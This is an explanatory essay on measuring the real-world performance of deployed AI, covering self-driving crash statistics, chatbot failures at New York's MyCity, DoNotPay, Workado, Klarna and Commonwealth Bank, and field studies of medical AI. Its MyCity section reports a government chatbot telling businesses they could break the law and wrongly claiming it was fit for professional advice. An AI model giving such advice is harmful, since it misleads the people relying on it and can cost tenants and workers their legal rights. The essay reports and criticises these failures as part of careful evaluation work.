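In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software kept switching its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other. With each switch it discarded her previous positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber gave up its self-driving unit in 2020.

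In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended the company's driverless permits, in part over what it said was Cruise's withholding of video of the dragging. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

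### What demonstrations and disengagement counts left out

In 2016 Tesla released a video of a car driving itself through Californian suburbs. The video opened by stating that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. A Tesla engineer later testified that the car had followed a route mapped in advance, that drivers had intervened during practice runs, and that a test car had hit a fence while trying to park. Like the 1954 translation program, the car did perform the task shown, but its developers had prepared that task for it.

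California required companies testing self-driving cars to report disengagements, the occasions when the software gave up control or a test driver had to take over for safety. Journalists used these reports to rank the companies. For 2019, Baidu came first with one disengagement every 18,050 miles, followed by Waymo with one every 13,219 and Cruise with one every 12,221.

Baidu's figure came from only six disengagements. The companies chose the roads, and a mile on an empty suburban street counted as much as a mile in central San Francisco. They also had to judge for themselves which takeovers were necessary for safety. Google, whose project became Waymo, replayed takeovers in a simulator and left out those it considered unnecessary. A company could also improve its figure by telling its drivers to intervene later, which would make testing more dangerous. Waymo and Cruise both publicly criticised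 the measure in early 2020. Their own figures were within 8% of each other and did not predict how differently the two companies would fare.

Even an honest count mostly records ordinary difficulties, while much of the danger comes from rare ones. Suppose a car drives perfectly except in one situation, which it meets on average once every 5 million miles and which causes a death one time in five. The car will cause a death every 25 million miles on average, nearly four times the rate for human drivers. A company that tests it for a million miles has an 82% chance of never meeting the situation.

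### How many miles are enough?

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Let p be the chance of a death in any one mile. The probability of no deaths in n miles is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

To be 95% confident that a car is no deadlier than human drivers, its developer needs a record so clean that a car exactly as deadly as they are would have only a 5% chance of matching it. Setting the expression to 0.05 gives

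$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p} = \frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. In 2016 no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. The required distance assumes no deaths, and rises to about 435 million miles after one death.

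The required distance shrinks as p grows, so evaluating more common events takes less driving. The next table applies the rule to the human crash rates that Waymo uses for its service areas.

| Event | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed with none observed |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.0109 (national) | 275 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or worse | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Crash in which an airbag deploys | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
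| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |

No large fleet will avoid every minor injury, so in practice researchers compare the number of crashes with the number they would expect from human drivers. But a low rate of minor crashes doesn't prove a low rate of fatal ones. The rule also holds only if the car stays the same while the miles accumulate, and companies keep changing the software.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not establish the safety of self-driving cars by test driving alone before putting them on sale. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) describes the resulting dilemma, in which deploying cars early might improve them faster and save more lives overall, but a few crashes could cause a backlash that stops the industry.

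### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. By July 2026 anyone could hail one of its cars in more than ten American cities. Waymo publishes its mileage and a list of its crashes, which outside researchers can check against federal reports. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the five metropolitan areas it analyses.

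Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance, 82% fewer with any injury, and 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed. These percentages imply about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58, and about 183 injury crashes instead of 1,024. Chance can't explain differences this large. Even with a count as small as 3, Waymo's true rate of serious crashes is below about 15% of the human rate, provided the human rate is right.

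The gains vary greatly by type of crash. The cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against 404 expected, and 7 with pedestrians, against 93. But a car that never speeds through a red light can still be hit from behind, and the cars had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, against 169 expected, a reduction of only 48%.

Waymo adjusted the human crash figures to make them comparable with its own. It used police records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, kept only passenger vehicles and left out freeways. It then gave more weight to human crash rates in the parts of each county where its cars drive most. It also raised the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, are not reported to police. For both human drivers and Waymo, it counted vehicles involved in crashes rather than crashes, because counting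 a two-car collision once for human drivers but counting every Waymo involved would make human drivers look safer than they are.

Critics can reasonably question the underreporting adjustment, since its 32% rate is a national estimate. Removing it lowers the expected number of injury crashes from 1,024 to about 696, and Waymo's reduction from 82% to 74%. Waymo therefore goes too far in calling the evidence "unequivocal" that at least 841 people avoided injury, because without the adjustment it had about 513 fewer injury crashes than expected. The large reduction in airbag crashes doesn't depend on the adjustment, because Waymo didn't apply it to those crashes.

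### An outside check

The company also wrote the comparison, but outsiders have tried another method. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body. They read crash descriptions in federal files and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Two of the three had to agree, and they discussed the remaining cases.

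The self-driving cars had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. That rate is 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Injury crashes were 81% less common.

The result depends heavily on which crashes the researchers chose to count. The files contained 372 driverless Waymo crashes, including many trivial scrapes. Counting them all gives 7.4 per million miles and makes Waymo look 83% worse than human drivers. The researchers excluded 308 of them, and Waymo's advantage would disappear only if they had wrongly excluded 139 of those. Across all companies, federal files mentioned police involvement in only 16% of the crashes the researchers judged not worth reporting. Adding back 16% of Waymo's excluded crashes would still leave its rate about 44% below the human rate.

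A remaining weakness is that the companies write the crash descriptions. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify similar reports and found that 18% of crashes with an airbag deployment looked too minor to report because the description never mentioned the airbag. Teoh and colleagues avoided this mistake by treating every recorded airbag deployment as reportable, but they also had to rely on Waymo's mileage figures.

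The two comparisons differ most in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes there and 76% fewer injury crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues use a human injury crash rate of 1.27 per million miles for the San Francisco area, which Waymo's correction for unreported crashes would raise to about 1.87. Waymo's own human rate is 6.71. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the extra weight Waymo gives to the crowded streets where its cars drive. This adjustment is sensible, because a downtown taxi shouldn't have to match the crash rate of a quiet suburb, but the 90% figure depends heavily on it. Measured against a human rate of 1.87, Waymo's reduction would be 64%. In Phoenix, correcting Teoh and colleagues' human rate in the same way gives almost exactly the rate that Waymo uses.

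### Slow roads, empty cars and average drivers

Both comparisons exclude freeways, but Waymo and human drivers still use different mixes of the remaining roads. Almost half of Waymo's crashes in the institute's study happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Nobody publishes human mileage by speed limit in a form that would let researchers correct for this. Quartz (2026) also reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Neither comparison can show how the cars would perform on an unmapped rural road or in heavy snow.

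Waymo's cars also often travel empty between customers, so fewer people are at risk of injury in a crash. About half of the cars in the institute's 64 crashes had no occupants. Jang found that 28% of several companies' more severe driverless crashes involved an injury, against 66% of comparable crashes involving human drivers. The figure was 44% for occupied driverless cars, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. They don't explain the drop in airbag crashes, because the airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

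The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. It is the right baseline for deciding whether replacing ordinary traffic with Waymos would reduce crashes, but a careful, sober driver would be harder to beat.

The evidence on deaths is still inconclusive. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistical comparison, even though its total is now close to the 275 million needed under the rule of three, which assumes a record with no deaths. The rule can't settle the matter because people have died in crashes that involved Waymo's cars, including crashes that other drivers caused. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) describes one in Dallas in August, after the period that Waymo's figures cover. Simply counting deaths would blame Waymo for collisions it could not have prevented.

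Crash rates can also miss dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis because some had driven past ramp closures, according to Miller (2026) in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*. Other Waymo cars had passed stopped school buses with their red lights flashing. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, regulators began investigating in November whether Waymo's software fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after the company said the fix was fully installed. Waymo had reported no collisions with the buses or children, so these incidents added nothing to its injury rate.

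### What Tesla publishes

Tesla sells driver-assistance software called Full Self-Driving, which still requires a person to supervise the car. Tesla builds the human baseline for its safety comparisons from national mileage and crash data, whereas Waymo matches its baseline to particular streets. Tesla's comparisons are also between people using the software and people driving without it, so they can't show how safe the software would be on its own. Drivers choose when to switch the software on, and may do so mostly on easy roads.

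A change in the mix of roads can also raise the overall crash rate, even if the software gets no worse, because city streets are harder to drive than highways. City driving rose from 36% to 42% of the miles in Tesla's reports between November 2025 and October 2026, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company.

Tesla's robotaxis are a separate service, and both critics and the company have drawn firm conclusions about them from little evidence. Fortune (2026) put their record in Austin at 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles. That is 17.5 per million miles, five times the human rate of 3.48 that Teoh and colleagues found for Austin. But the 14 came from federal reports, which include crashes that people might not report to the police. If only 22% were serious enough to be reported to the police, as in the institute's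 study, Tesla's rate would be about 3.9, close to the human one. The true rate is probably between 3.9 and 17.5, because regulators had raised the reporting threshold just before Tesla's service began. The cars also had human monitors on board to prevent crashes.

Tesla began removing the monitors in January 2026. In July it claimed 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents". In *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*, Dow (2026) points out that government documents listed at least 17 incidents by May, although most happened while monitors were still in use.

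The company's first robotaxi safety report, in October, offered better evidence. DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a machine-written Chinese news brief, reports a total of 4.99 million kilometres (3.1 million miles) with no injuries or airbag deployments. Human drivers would have had about nine injury crashes and four airbag crashes over that distance. By the rule of three, these results suggest an injury crash rate below a third of the human rate and an airbag crash rate below three quarters of it.

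Tesla does not seem to have exaggerated the human injury rate, since nine in 3.1 million miles is 2.9 per million, slightly below Waymo's figure for Austin. But the brief includes California, where drivers still supervise the cars and may have prevented some crashes. On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether that total also included supervised miles.

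### The names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

In 2022 California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading customers by calling its driver-assistance products "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". Tesla's website had also said the system was designed to make trips without any action by the person in the driver's seat. Tesla replied that it told customers to stay attentive and that customers understood the limits.

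In December 2025 an administrative judge agreed with the department and proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state. The department gave the company time to change its marketing instead. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving, and it stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California. In February 2026 the department announced that it would not impose the suspension.

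The case was about what the names led customers to believe, so the department did not have to prove that the software was more dangerous than a human driver. A disclaimer further down the page did not excuse a name that contradicted it. Federal regulators have taken a similar approach to unsupported claims about other AI products.

### Years late and partly kept

In 2016, Lyft expected to replace most drivers within five years. Selling a taxi business because of that forecast would have been far too early. It would also have been wrong to conclude after the Cruise crash in 2023 that driverless taxis did not work, because Waymo was already carrying passengers without drivers. Its mileage soon grew quickly.

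As of late 2026, the companies have still not delivered the cars they promised, which people could buy and send anywhere. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions. Passengers can instead use driverless taxis within defined areas, with remote staff available to help. In China, Baidu reported 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in autumn 2025, but the American crash comparisons don't show how safe those cars are.

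Waymo's results don't transfer to Tesla either. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026) that Tesla had 1,507 driverless vehicles registered in Texas in November and Waymo had 1,321. A registered car may not be carrying passengers, and a larger fleet is not evidence of a safer one. American companies must report crashes to the federal government but not the miles they drive. Teoh and colleagues recommend requiring them to report mileage by month, place and type of supervision, which would let outsiders calculate every company's crash rate, not only Waymo's.

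## Chatbots for official advice, legal help and customer service

Chatbot errors are harder to count than car crashes. A person who believes a wrong answer has no reason to complain, so the error may go unrecorded. Anyone who wants to know how often a chatbot is wrong has to check its answers.

### New York's MyCity chatbot

In October 2023 New York City released a chatbot for people starting or running a business. It ran on Microsoft's AI services, and the city promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages", including advice on avoiding violations and fines.

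Five months later, reporters asked the chatbot questions with settled legal answers. The table below draws on The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law By This NYC AI Chatbot*. The answers on lockouts and rent limits come from a test by Rosalind Black, a housing director at Legal Services NYC.

| Question | Chatbot's answer | The law |
|---|---|---|
| Must landlords accept tenants with housing vouchers? | No | Yes, except in some small buildings where the landlord or their family lives |
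| Can a restaurant refuse cash? | Yes | No, since 2020 |
| Can an employer take workers' tips? | Yes | No, though tips can sometimes count towards the minimum wage |
| Can a landlord lock out a tenant? | Yes | Not after the tenant has lived there for 30 days |
| Are there limits on rent? | No | Yes, for the city's many rent-stabilised homes |
| Can a funeral home conceal its prices? | Yes | No, under federal rules |

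The answers also varied. The bot once told a Markup reporter that landlords did have to accept vouchers, but it gave the opposite answer to all ten colleagues who asked.

The city built the bot to keep businesses out of trouble, but it gave wrong answers about basic rules. The reporters chose the questions, so their results can't show what share of all the bot's answers were wrong. A city spokesperson said the bot had given thousands of people "timely, accurate answers", which may be true.

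City officials had been confident in the chatbot. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence It's Encouraging Illegal Behavior* (2024) reports that Kevin Kim, the small business commissioner, said at a panel that March that the bot had "garnered trust". He brought up an Air Canada chatbot that had misinformed a customer about refunds, and said, "That can't happen to government."

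After the first article appeared, Mayor Eric Adams kept the bot online and promised to fix it. His chief adviser compared it to the early days of the online map service MapQuest, which improved with time. But bad legal advice is usually harder to notice than a wrong map, because a landlord who illegally turns away a tenant may not learn that the advice was wrong until the tenant sues.

The city also warned users not to treat the responses as legal or professional advice and to check them against the links provided. In The Markup's tests, the bot often gave no links, and it answered yes when asked whether it could be used for professional business advice.

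The city later improved some answers and appeared to restrict which questions the bot would accept. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the bot "functionally unusable" and said he would end it to save about half a million dollars. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*, the city had taken it down by 4 February. Mamdani's spokesperson said the idea of ending it came from the earlier reporting, so the decision is weak evidence of how well the bot worked by 2026.

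### Testing a chatbot with known answers

An agency could use the reporters' method, with a few changes, to test a chatbot before launching it. It should draw the questions at random from records of real inquiries, such as phone logs, emails and website searches. A project team that writes its own questions will tend to use the wording of the official pages, which makes the questions easier for the bot. People who contact an office misspell words, leave out facts and ask in other languages.

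Specialists should write down the right answer to each question, and the rule behind it, before they see the bot's answer. Otherwise fluent wording can sway them, just as fluent mistranslations fooled some of the raters in the 1966 translation experiment. If the specialists can't agree on an answer, the bot should probably refer that question to a person.

The testers then ask each question several times, in fresh sessions. Suppose the bot gets a question wrong 30% of the time. One attempt has a 30% chance of revealing this, but five attempts have a chance of

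$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%$$

A question should count as failed if any of its answers is wrong.

Even a perfect result proves less than it seems to. The calculation behind the 275 million miles for self-driving cars also works for questions. If a bot passes n randomly chosen questions, the highest failure rate e that the result leaves plausible is

$$e = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a bot answers all 20 test questions correctly, e is 14%, and if it answers all 200 correctly in a longer test, e is 1.5%. If the public asks 10,000 questions a month, a bot that passed the 20-question test could still get about 1,400 wrong, and one that passed the 200-question test about 150. Asking the same 20 questions ten times each is not equivalent to asking 200 different questions, because the bot may fail on a topic that none of the 20 covers.

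Testers should count harmful errors separately, because wrong advice about a lockout can leave a family homeless, while a wrong opening time only wastes an afternoon. Suppose a wrong answer to 30 of the 200 questions could lead someone to break the law or lose a home. If the chatbot fails none of those 30, its harmful failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 9.5%, even though the limit for all questions is 1.5%. An agency that wants the 1.5% limit for the dangerous questions needs about 200 of them.

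The agency should also count refusals separately, because a bot that declines every question makes no errors. It can put the same questions to its phone staff and its website's search box for comparison, since those make mistakes too. It should repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the instructions. Language models have improved greatly since 2024, so MyCity's failures are not a reason to assume a new chatbot would fail.

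### DoNotPay's "robot lawyer"

DoNotPay charged subscribers $36 every two months for what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". It offered to draft contracts and "ironclad" demand letters, and to help people sue in small claims court. Its website credited the *Los Angeles Times* with a quotation that compared the service favourably with human lawyers, but the quotation came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a part of the newspaper's site where young people post their own work.

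*In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, a complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, alleged that DoNotPay never tested whether its legal features worked like a human lawyer. The FTC also alleged that employees had not checked the quality of most of the legal documents and advice, and that the company had hired no lawyers to do so.

According to the complaint, when an assault victim clicked "Sue Now", the chatbot asked for a "short phrase" about the incident and then for any further questions or concerns. Whatever the subscriber typed, it gave the same irrelevant reply about updating personal details. The service then produced a half-page letter containing the phrase, a demand for money and a warning about costs. DoNotPay used OpenAI's technology, but a better language model would not have fixed the problem, because the form collected almost no facts.

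DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court ruled on them. The FTC's final order, issued in January 2025, required it to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also barred the company from claiming that the service performs like a lawyer or any other professional without "competent and reliable evidence". The order defines this as tests, studies or similar evidence that qualified people have produced objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. For example, DoNotPay could give the same cases to its service and to several lawyers, then have other lawyers grade the resulting documents without knowing who or what wrote them.

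Long before chatbots, an FTC (1984) policy statement on advertising said that a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. A company that advertises that "tests prove" a claim must have those tests. In other cases, how much evidence it needs depends on factors such as the harm a false claim would do, the cost of gathering evidence and what experts in the field consider reasonable. A company that lacks this evidence when it makes a claim breaks the rule even if the claim turns out to be true, although the FTC will often decline to sue in that case. A buyer can apply the same standard by asking a vendor what evidence it had for a figure on the day it published it.

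### Workado's 98% accuracy claim

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, mostly to marketers and other writers who wanted to know whether their work would look machine-made. It advertised 98.3% accuracy and said the tool had been trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students in Norway built the model behind Workado's tool for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it on summaries of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The 98.3% figure came from their test on academic text. They also published results for other kinds of writing, where the model's best overall accuracy was 74.5% and it caught only 53.2% of the AI-written text. Workado did not test the model on the marketing copy that its customers submitted.

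The FTC blurred these two lower figures. Its April 2025 announcement gave 53% as the tool's accuracy on general text and quoted an official who said it "did no better than a coin toss". But a coin would also wrongly flag half of all human writing. If the students used equal amounts of human and AI text, and both figures come from the same test, the model correctly cleared about 96% of the human text:

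$$\frac{53.2\% + 95.8\%}{2} = 74.5\%$$

Such a tool would be much better than a coin toss for a teacher worried about false accusations. It would still be a bad purchase for Workado's main customers, who needed it to catch AI text, and 74.5% is far below the advertised figure.

The FTC finalised its order in August 2025. Workado must have evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work when it makes the claim, and must keep that evidence. *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) adds that the company must post a description of the evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. This rule is useful for buyers. In this case, they could have found the students' results online if they had known which model Workado was using.

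### The FTC's course in 2025 and 2026

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the FTC to review past orders and seek to change any that unduly burdened AI innovation. In December the agency set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, a writing tool that could generate product reviews. In *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, Mufarrige (2026), head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, argued that the agency should not condemn a technology because somebody might misuse it. But the Rytr case concerned what users might do with the tool, not false claims about its abilities.

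The FTC has kept pursuing false claims about AI. DLA Piper's *Top points from Growth Cave* (2026) quotes the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, as saying that AI companies "not infrequently" make "wildly inaccurate" claims. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over an "Active Listening" service. The firms had said the service used AI to target advertisements based on conversations near people's devices. The FTC alleged that the service did not listen to conversations and that the firms were reselling email lists at a markup.

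*A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) also describes a policy statement that the FTC proposed in July 2026. Under the proposal, a wrong answer from an AI system would not necessarily break the law, but a company could break the law by misrepresenting how likely wrong answers are. A vendor would then have good reason to run a known-answer test before advertising a chatbot's reliability.

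These cases take time, and customers have usually paid before a case ends. DoNotPay promised California's bar association in January 2022 that it would stop calling itself a robot lawyer, and the FTC's order came three years later.

### Klarna and the work of 700 agents

The FTC also sued Air AI, which had advertised that its software could replace human customer service staff. Other companies have made such claims about their own operations, and mainly managers, investors and employees rely on those claims.

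In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced the first month's results of an assistant built with OpenAI. According to the company's figures, reproduced in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month*, the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and was doing "the equivalent work of 700 full-time agents". Klarna also said that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents and resolved their problems in under 2 minutes, compared with 11 before, and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%. Fortune (2024) reported that the assistant's apparent success was already changing whom Klarna hired.

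The figure of 700 depends on how Klarna converted chats into jobs. If 700 people handled 2.3 million conversations, each would handle about 156 per working day, or one every three minutes. The figure isn't necessarily inflated, because agents often handle several chats at once and Klarna may have allowed for the assistant getting easier questions. But another company can't apply it to its own staff without knowing how Klarna did the conversion.

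Klarna later brought people back. *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, from the investment research firm Sacra, reports that in mid-2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said people would serve VIP customers while AI answered the easy questions. Klarna also tried recruiting agents from its own customers, who could log in when demand rose. By early 2026, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents, so the return to human service is poor evidence that the assistant failed at routine questions. It does suggest that a company can automate most of its chats and still need people for the rest.

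### The 45 jobs at Commonwealth Bank

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI "voice bot" to answer calls. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to the union's account in Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*.

Staff disagreed. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* says that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal for refusing to share call figures. The bank reversed the job cuts in August. In a statement quoted in HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, it apologised and said its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations".

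The bank did not say that the voice bot had failed, and both sides' figures could be true, since the bot may have taken 2,000 calls a week while other calls rose by more than that. But even the bank's figure was weak support for cutting 45 jobs. At 38 hours a week, 45 people work 1,710 hours, so 2,000 calls would fill their time only if each took about 51 minutes. If staff spent only half their time on calls, each call would still have to last about 26 minutes, which is long for the "simple queries" that the bank said it was automating.

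### Which records settle the claim

A company that wants to know how much work a bot saves should measure the hours its staff still have to work:

$$H = (N_s + rN_b) \times t$$

Here N_s is the number of customers who go straight to staff, N_b is the number who start with the bot, r is the share of those who start with the bot but still need a person, and t is the average staff time per contact.

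Suppose a company's staff used to answer 30,000 contacts a month at 10 minutes each, for a total of 5,000 hours. After it adds a bot, contacts rise to 36,000 because chatting is easier than phoning. The bot takes 24,000 of them, but a quarter of those customers later need a person. The staff now get mostly hard questions, which take 15 minutes on average:

$$H = (12{,}000 + 0.25 \times 24{,}000) \times 0.25 = 4{,}500 \text{ hours}$$

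The company can truthfully announce that its bot handles two-thirds of contacts, although the staff's workload has fallen by only 10%.

Three sets of records supply the missing numbers. Transfers show how often the bot passes a customer to a person. Repeat contacts show how often a chat that looked finished was not, provided the company also counts customers who give up on the chat and phone instead. Total workload includes overtime and any hours managers spend answering phones. The company should check it against waiting times, because staff hours can also fall when customers wait longer.

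Klarna's 25% drop in repeat inquiries was therefore more informative than its assistant's two-thirds share of chats. But if the assistant got the easier questions, fewer of its customers would have come back anyway. A customer who believes a wrong answer doesn't come back either, so a company still has to check a sample of the answers.

Comparing workload before and after a launch can also make a good bot look bad. Calls to a bank may rise because of a change in interest rates or a broken app, and might have risen further without the bot. A company can measure the bot's effect by sending a random half of its customers to the bot first and the other half straight to staff, then comparing the total staff time each half needs over the next few weeks. It has to run this test before cutting the jobs, because it needs enough staff to serve the second half.

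## Medical AI that passed its tests and the people who then used it

A known-answer test measures whether a system's answers are right, but not whether a nurse can get an answer during a busy clinic or whether a patient will understand it and act on it. Some of the best evidence on these questions comes from medicine, where researchers have run field studies and randomised trials of AI with the people who use it.

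### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, is a leading cause of preventable blindness. In Thailand's screening programme, nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to specialists, who can take weeks to reply. Google built a system that could give a result within minutes, with more than 90% accuracy. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used the system.

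The system rejected photographs below a set quality to protect its accuracy. But the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. According to MIT Technology Review's account of the fieldwork by Beede and colleagues, the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Clinics told those patients to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses lost time retaking photographs, and they were frustrated when the system rejected pictures in which they could see no disease. Slow internet connections also delayed the results. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that "for the first two hours we could only screen 10 patients".

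An accuracy figure doesn't reflect these problems if it covers only the images that the system accepted. Suppose 1,000 patients attend and the system rejects the photographs of 210. If it correctly assesses 95% of the other 790, its developer can report 95% accuracy, but only about 750 of the 1,000 patients, or 75%, get a correct answer.

A larger study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics and had better results. The system caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked the same images. It was as good as the specialists at clearing healthy patients.

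These results don't show that Google had fixed the earlier problems. The larger study ran from December 2018 to March 2020, and Beede and colleagues did their fieldwork alongside a study of the system's accuracy, so the better results may not have come after the problems they observed. The larger study also left out patients whose eyes nobody could photograph. Of the rest, 31.5% were referred, including people with unreadable images as well as people with signs of disease. The system still depended on clinics to take good photographs, which it could read at least as well as a specialist.

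### Chatbots and 1,298 members of the public

University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes a randomised trial of people using chatbots for medical questions, such as what to do about a headache, without a nurse to help. Andrew Bean, the trial's lead author, also led the review of 445 benchmarks described earlier.

The researchers recruited 1,298 people in Britain and gave them medical scenarios written by doctors. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a search engine. Participants then said what condition might explain the symptoms and what the patient should do, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table draws on The Decoder's *AI's medical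 skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* and VentureBeat's *Just add humans*.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using a model | 34.5% at most | about 44% |
| Control group | 47.0% | similar to people using a model |

The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but people who used them did worse than people who didn't.

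The right-hand column matters more for safety, because someone can go to the emergency department without knowing what their illness is called. The models did much worse on this measure, even without a person involved. A buyer who chose a model for its diagnoses would have picked Llama 3, which was the best at naming conditions but gave the worst advice on what to do about them.

### Where the diagnosis got lost

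In the GPT-4o conversations, information was lost both when people described the problem and when they drew conclusions from the chatbot's replies. The model named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time when it received the full scenario, but in only 65.7% of conversations where people described the scenario in their own words, a drop of about 29 percentage points. At most 34.5% of the participants' final answers included a relevant condition, a further drop of at least 31 points.

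Much of the first loss came from details people left out. One participant, whose scenario described gallstones, told Command R+ about severe stomach pains after a takeaway but not where the pain was. The model suggested indigestion, and the participant gave that as the answer. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most tests skip this stage because the question writers have already turned a vague worry into a clear medical problem.

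The models' advice also changed with small differences in wording. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes two people who had the same scenario, a bleed around the brain. Both told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One said they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and the model told them to get medical help immediately. The other called it a "terrible headache", and the model suggested a migraine and rest in a dark room. The second person had not mentioned that the headache was sudden, an important warning sign that a doctor would have asked about and the model could have asked about too.

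The second loss happened even when the chatbot suggested the right condition. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and participants had to choose among them without the knowledge they had turned to a chatbot for. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a family doctor who worked on the trial adds that participants did not always notice or remember the right diagnosis when it appeared.

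### Why simulated patients gave the wrong answer

Recruiting more than a thousand people is expensive, so developers often test a chatbot with another language model playing the user. The Oxford researchers also tried this, telling a model to act as the patient, use everyday words, keep its messages short and not draw on medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. A developer who relied on that figure would have expected real chatbot users to beat the control group's 47.0%, but they did worse.

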